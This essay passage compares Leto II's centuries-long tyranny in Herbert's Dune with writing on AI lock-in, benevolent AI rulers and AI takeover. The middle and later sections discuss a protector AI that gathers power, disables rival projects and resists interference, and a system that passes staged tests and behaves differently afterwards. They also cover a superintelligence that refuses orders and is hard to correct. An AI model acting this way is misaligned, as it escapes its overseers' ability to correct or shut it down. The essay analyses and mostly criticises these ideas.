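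But he had to breed for it, since selection under a tyrant might otherwise just as easily favour people who avoid attention. The argument also has little force against rulers that do not evolve, such as exact digital copies, which have almost no mutations for selection to work on. Such rulers might not even need to coerce anyone, as Forethought suggests they could design their subjects to approve of them, the reverse of what Leto does.

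Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* gives reasons to doubt that any ruler, even a machine, could lock in its values. It argues that every set of values rests on assumptions about the world, and a ruler who transforms the world makes those assumptions obsolete. Liberty, for example, was a fairly clear idea in eighteenth-century America, but its own success has made it ambiguous. A great power must also divide its work among specialised parts whose practical interests conflict, and without an outside enemy they have no reason to hold together. Palladium adds that results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit how far a formal system can model itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years trying to design a provably stable agent and gave up.

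The theorems prove less than Palladium's argument needs, because they limit what a system can prove about itself, and a lasting order needs only a high probability of staying much the same. The point about obsolete values is stronger. Finnveden and colleagues have only a grim answer to it, which is that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to think about anything that might unsettle it. So Palladium's argument is weaker against an order that is willing to stagnate than against one that keeps growing. Finnveden and colleagues are also most confident about the stagnant kind. They think a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. They are less sure about trillions of years, but still think it more likely than not if no aliens interfere.

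### A long peace, but not a long reflection

Some philosophers want a different sort of stable period. *What is existential security* sets out Ord's three-phase plan for humanity: make ourselves safe, take our time deciding what future we want, and then try to achieve it. MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on the second phase, called the "long reflection", before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or spreading to the stars.

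Leto's peace is long and stable, and he doesn't impose a utopia at the end of it. MacAskill also wants to leave the final outcome open. He argues, in an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, that locking in today's best guesses could preserve mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

Leto's peace otherwise differs from the one MacAskill proposes. MacAskill wants people to debate what a good life is, with free speech so that better ideas can spread. Leto has made up his mind before the peace begins, and he uses it to teach his subjects a lesson. When it ends, famine and centuries of confinement drive them to leave for the stars, which is the most irreversible step available to them.

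Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to protect a long reflection and limit competition between nations could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger. The objection also applies to Leto's empire, but Leto recognizes the danger, and his solution is to die. A council or machine in charge of a long reflection would need another way to end its own power.

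### Does scattering keep the future open?

Whether Leto's empire is a case of lock-in depends partly on who leaves it. Finnveden and colleagues think colonists could carry a single set of values across whole galaxies if every expedition copied it exactly. A civilization that spread this way would be both scattered and locked in. Leto's emigrants have no common programme and raise their children in the ordinary way, so their values diverge.

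It also depends on whether settlers can keep what they take. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the sun's output would be enough to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light. They suspect that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrives first could hold them indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk* ranks this as one of the two most plausible routes to lock-in, along with institutions enforced by AGI. Scattering would then prevent anyone from ruling everyone, but it would replace one possible tyrant with many, each secure at home, and many people might still be unable to escape their ruler.

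In Herbert's universe, however, the Honored Matres destroy planets with ease, and people survive mainly by being hard to find. No settlement can count on keeping its values forever, because it might be destroyed.

The opposite worry is that scattered people are too dangerous to one another. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, accepts that spreading out protects humanity from local disasters such as asteroids. But some disasters might spread across a galaxy, and every new settlement is another place where one could start. If each settlement has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of setting one off, the total risk with a thousand settlements is about one in a million per century. With a hundred billion settlements, we should expect about a hundred such disasters per century.

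Some of Stone's examples may be physically impossible, such as vacuum decay, a bubble of altered physics that would expand at the speed of light. Others are more plausible, such as self-replicating machines that travel between stars and wipe out life, which are close to the weapon the Ixians once considered. Distance would only delay such machines, which may be why Leto wants people to be hidden as well as far apart.

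A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could put part of civilization beyond the reach of any one disaster. Speed alone would not be enough, because a disaster that spreads at the speed of light will eventually catch anything slower. The expansion of the universe might be enough, since in 100 to 150 billion years it will cut off our local group of galaxies from all the others. In Herbert's novels, some emigrants get out of reach sooner by going to other universes.

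In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone considers keeping the number of independent settlements low enough to monitor, or creating an enforcer with more resources than anyone else. Stone worries that the enforcer would be "in deep tension with free will". Either remedy would require somebody who can still find and reach every settlement, and Leto spent 3,500 years making that impossible.

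## How writers on AI have used the story

Few people who write about powerful AI mention Leto, though his reign raises many of the same questions. Those who refer to *Dune* usually use other parts of it. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* is about the Butlerian Jihad. *The Voice* (2024), a paper on trustworthy conversational agents, draws on the Bene Gesserit because the noble houses thought the sisterhood was advising them when it was manipulating and breeding them.

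Only about eight pieces explicitly connect Leto with AI or with effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible that has shaped much of the thinking on AI risk. They are a book review, an essay on another fantasy series, an essay about bureaucracy and a blog reply to it, two short web pages, a forum exchange and one peer-reviewed article. Only the book review uses Leto at length as a model for an AI that people might build. The latest dated piece is from May 2025, so the 2026 debate about AI rulers seems not to have mentioned him.

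### An AI that guards against AI

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) was an anonymous finalist in the blog's reader contest. The reviewer admits to not being an AI expert and thinks Herbert probably did not intend the parallel.

The review calls Leto "a sort of anti-AI AI". He is a biological mind that came out of humanity, surpassed it, and now pursues goals that his subjects did not choose and do not understand. The reviewer thinks Leto is mostly afraid of machines. In the short term he stops people from building computers, and in the long term he breeds people who could threaten an AI the way AI threatens us. The breeding matters more, because a protector that arose by accident could be destroyed by another AI or go insane. People are safe only when they can protect themselves, so Leto has to create people who do not need him and can destroy him, which the reviewer treats as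 one goal.

The reviewer then turns this into a proposal for the real world. It assumes that some form of all-powerful AI is unavoidable, in which case one AI will probably dominate. People could try to avoid building the wrong one, but they would have to succeed "for the rest of eternity", so avoidance only postpones the fatal mistake. The reviewer instead wants people to build the right one as quickly as possible and let it become strong enough to keep malicious AIs from gaining a foothold. But a perfect protector would keep people as pets, and the *Dune* novels suggest that soft conditions make people weak. Blocking rivals should therefore be only the AI's secondary goal. Its main goal should be to work out what makes people human and strengthen those traits until people can face AIs on equal terms.

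In the novel, Leto is less strict than this, since he tolerates the Ixians' navigation project. A protector that followed his example would have to tell useful machines from dangerous ones, which is harder than banning them all.

According to Palladium, the AI alignment community in general shares the reviewer's expectation that one AI will dominate. Palladium thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had this in mind in 2019 when he said his company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe".

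The reviewer assumes without argument that such an AI is inevitable. The belief may also help make itself true, as Paul suspected of his visions. If several groups accept the argument, each will hurry to build the AI it considers right and have less time to check its work.

Even if all-powerful AI is inevitable, delay can be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds a malicious AI. The chance of getting through a century is only about 37%, so the reviewer is right that people can't rely on avoidance forever. But suppose also that a protector built today has a 50% chance of being benevolent, and one built after twenty more years of research has an 80% chance. People have about an 82% chance of getting through those twenty years, so waiting gives them roughly a 65% chance of a good outcome, against 50% if they build at once. Building at once is better if the yearly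 risk is above about 2.3%. These numbers are invented, but the reviewer's conclusion depends on the real ones.

A benevolent protector would also be hard to recognize. An AI that wanted to shield people from its rivals would gather power, disable competing projects and resist interference, and so would an AI that simply wanted to rule. The reviewer comes close to this problem when he remarks that the rightness of Leto's actions is a verifiable fact in the novels, at least in the sense that Leto can verify it "to his satisfaction". Leto's subjects have no way to verify it themselves. Developers have some checks that those subjects lack, since they can run copies of an AI in staged situations and see whether it abuses power when it gets the chance. But a system that can recognize a test could pass it and behave differently afterwards.

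The reviewer would have the protector let go once people can stand up to AIs without it. But somebody has to decide when that is, and the obvious judge is the protector itself. And if AIs keep improving, people will have to keep getting stronger to match them, so the protector will always have a reason to stay longer.

Leto has a better test. He knows he has succeeded when Siona vanishes from his visions. An AI's equivalent might be a shutdown mechanism that it can neither predict nor disable. But people who can destroy their protector may still need it. They might shut it down in anger a century too early and let in the rivals it had been holding back. In the novel, people become able to kill Leto and to survive without him at about the same time, because he arranges it.

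### Acting before the machines can

*The Second Apocalypse*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is mainly about R. Scott Bakker's fantasy novels, but it also offers an unusual interpretation of *Dune*. Gwern thinks prescience in the series works backwards as well as forwards. On this reading, people who foresee a future enable their future selves to reach back and bring it about, which creates a stable time loop where the future causes the past that leads to it.

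These loops are nested, and the larger ones control the smaller ones. Guild navigators and others with weak prescience control only small regions of space and time. Paul's loop covers his whole life, including its beginning. The Bene Gesserit had ordered his mother, Jessica, to bear a daughter, but she had a son for reasons she could never fully explain. Gwern proposes that Paul's possible existence made her do it. The same loop then traps him, because at almost every turn a different choice would have got him killed or prevented his birth.

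In *Dune Messiah*, Paul foresees only a daughter, but his concubine Chani gives birth to twins, a girl and a boy, and his vision fails at that moment. Gwern takes this to mean that the newborn Leto, a stronger seer, has overridden Paul's vision, so that Leto's loop encloses his father's.

A larger loop might have enclosed Leto's. He sees distant futures in which prescient Ixian machines have surpassed human beings, and these machines could have steered the past towards their own invention. The Golden Path stops them by hiding much of humanity from prescience thousands of years in advance. Leto can do this only because the Butlerian Jihad delayed the machines and he came first. When such machines do appear, they are "too late, in both a logical and a temporal sense".

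The novels offer some support for this. *Dune notes*, on the same website, points to an appendix in *Dune* which concludes that the Bene Gesserit blundered over Paul because of "an even higher plan". But Gwern is unsure how much of the scheme Herbert intended, since an author can easily add another loop around an existing one, and finds no hint of Leto's loop in the first book. The claim that prescient machines appear at the end of *Chapterhouse: Dune* is even more doubtful, because the couple in its last scene seem to be shape-changers.

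If Gwern is right, Leto had to act first, because whoever closes the outermost time loop wins permanently and latecomers can only live within the history the winner has fixed. The closest real idea is that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might prevent anyone from building another. But a latecomer in AI could still catch up, find allies or steal the technology, and no leader could change the past. So the time loops give AI developers no extra reason to hurry.

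Time loops also make Leto look worse, because a stable loop need not be a good one. The machines' history would have been as consistent as his. Leto also needed Paul to win the throne to secure his own birth. *Dune notes* considers the possibility that Leto reached back in time and forced his father into the holy war, in which case Leto shares the blame for sixty-one billion deaths.

Forum readers have also argued about whether the Golden Path is an idea about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster. One reader suggested that the Bene Gesserit were breeding a perfect reasoner to find the few futures in which humanity survives. Someone replied that nobody before Leto shows any knowledge of the coming extinction, and that the Bene Gesserit say only that they want humanity to grow up. Leto's plan is about existential risk, since its whole purpose is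 to prevent extinction.

### Leto as a political example

Virgil Kurkjian's "Leto among the Machines", an essay on the forum LessWrong, is less about Leto than its title suggests. In a blog reply, *Nemesis Among the Machines*, Adamas Nemesis explains that Kurkjian defends Dune's ban on computers with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kurkjian would rather have gifted people make decisions, because machines and bureaucracies rely on simple measures that people learn to game. Adamas Nemesis puts more of the blame on officials who hide behind rules, and wants every decision to have someone to credit or blame. The reply argues that "Behind the computer there is the man", so this includes decisions by supposedly unbiased AI judges.

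Goodhart's law is also a problem for the protector that the Astral Codex Ten reviewer wants. To strengthen what makes people human, the protector would need a way to measure it, and a powerful AI might find ways to raise the score without making anyone stronger. But although rules are easy to game, they also restrain the people in charge, and Kurkjian's remedy leads back towards a ruler like Leto, who is supremely gifted and decides everything by his own judgment.

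Two other writers compare Leto with effective altruists, though neither considers how an AI should rule. *Effective Altruism and Longtermism*, a hostile 2022 blog post by someone who had first heard of the movement the night before, says that one strand of it is "Leto II's golden path". It accuses both of believing that they can solve every problem with enough intelligence and capital or, in Leto's case, prescience and spice. Its author asks whether people have autonomy, can move to new places and have a fair share in decisions, and Leto's subjects would have to answer no to all three. The charge fits MacAskill, the person the post discusses most, much less well because he wants to keep the long-term future open. *Philosophy*, a short page on a *Dune* fan site, presents Leto as an extreme effective altruist but without the hostility.

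Valerio Moccia's peer-reviewed article *God-Emperors and Their Mankind* (2025) compares Leto with the Emperor of Mankind in the war game Warhammer 40,000, whom machinery and daily human sacrifices keep barely alive. Moccia argues that ordinary political legitimacy is not enough to justify a ruler whose lifespan, abilities and perception differ so much from his subjects', and that both emperors rely on religion instead. Leto deliberately builds a cult around himself. The Emperor wanted a secular empire, but his followers made him a god after injuries confined him to his throne.

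Moccia mentions AI only briefly, saying that the same gap raises questions about AI in positions of authority. The article also calls Demerzel, an immortal android in the television series *Foundation*, a figure like Leto "in artificial form", because she secretly manipulates events so that humanity survives. The Warhammer story adds a difficulty that the Astral Codex Ten reviewer does not consider. A protector might want people to outgrow it and find that they would rather worship it, though two fictional emperors can't show that every superhuman ruler would need a religion.

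### The 2026 debate on benevolent AI rule

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise", in *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. The essay is about Leto's kind of government, though it does not mention *Dune*. Barak is partly responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested with considerable uncertainty that AI systems might one day give people resources based on what the systems think is worth rewarding. Barak compares this to parents rewarding and punishing their children, and thinks such a parent would be close to a benevolent dictator. *What kind of AI god should we create* adds that people might lose their dignity and the chance to learn from their mistakes if an AI made all the hard decisions.

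Barak agrees that power could easily become concentrated, because the best AI systems keep getting bigger and few can afford them. But he thinks people can choose otherwise, even if they have to give up some safety or efficiency. He points out that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. He ends by warning that centralized control of AI may not lead to a decentralized future, just as bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes.

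This is a direct objection to the Golden Path, since Leto takes control of everything to scatter it. Leto's success isn't evidence against Barak, because Herbert could decide how the plan turned out. The comparison with Soviet spies is less convincing, since people can later regret overreacting to spies, but nobody would be left to regret an underreaction that killed everyone. Barak also says little about how to keep power distributed, except that developers must build this into how they make and deploy AI.

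*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* is much more pessimistic. It argues that even an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI), one that does what it is supposed to do, would probably lead to dictatorship, because whoever controls it could defeat any opposition. If DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds one and the head of the project decides to seize power, the superintelligence can defeat any army the president sends, and the agency can refuse if Congress orders it to hand over control. It therefore makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds one first.

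The essay allows for two escapes. AI might develop slowly, with control so widely shared that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse any order to violate people's rights. In that case people would be free only because their protector allowed it, as Leto's subjects are when he finally lets them go. This would also be risky, because a machine that nobody can order to abandon democracy is hard to correct if its designers made a mistake, and it might prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government. A commenter doubts that democracy would mean much in such a world, since a superintelligence could legally manipulate public opinion to get whatever result it wanted.

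The essay may overestimate what force can do. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not use it to establish stable governments, because governing takes cooperation. Even Leto needs Moneo and the Fish Speakers, though a ruler with an automated army might not.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to the broader idea that the path to a good future is narrow and that small errors could bring permanent catastrophe. They defend market economies under democratic government as the best way to navigate the far future, even after transformative AI and the settlement of space. They argue that people who predict disaster underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies avoid similar predicted disasters before. If they are right, a society that could correct its mistakes would have little need for a Golden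 Path. But in those earlier crises no single agent could defeat everyone else, so they don't show whether the same institutions would survive an agent that could.

### Where the comparison breaks

Herbert stipulates that Leto can see the future, an advantage no real AI ruler would have. An AI might forecast much better than people do, but it would still be estimating, and over thousands of years it would make mistakes. It would have to change its plans when its forecasts turned out wrong, and if it refused, people would need some way to force it to. Leto's subjects have no such power over him until the end, and the plan works only because he rarely needs correcting.

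Readers also know what Leto wants, because Herbert gives them Leto's private thoughts as well as his journals. An AI can write at length about its reasons, but nobody can assume that the text describes what drives its behaviour. Its developers are in much the same position as Siona, who has to judge Leto by what he does and what he chooses to show her.

Leto begins as a human. He carries his ancestors' memories, falls in love, and after 3,500 years is lonely and bored. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer notes that these feelings make him take risks, and that his enemies exploit them by designing Hwi Noree to appeal to him. His feelings tie him to the people he rules, give them a way to influence him, and help explain why he is willing to die. An AI might have no such feelings, and there is no reason to expect it to tire of ruling.

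*What kind of AI god should we create* suggests letting an aligned superintelligence learn as a human does, through simulation. That might help, but many tyrants had human childhoods. Moccia describes Leto himself as becoming increasingly alien to his subjects over the centuries.
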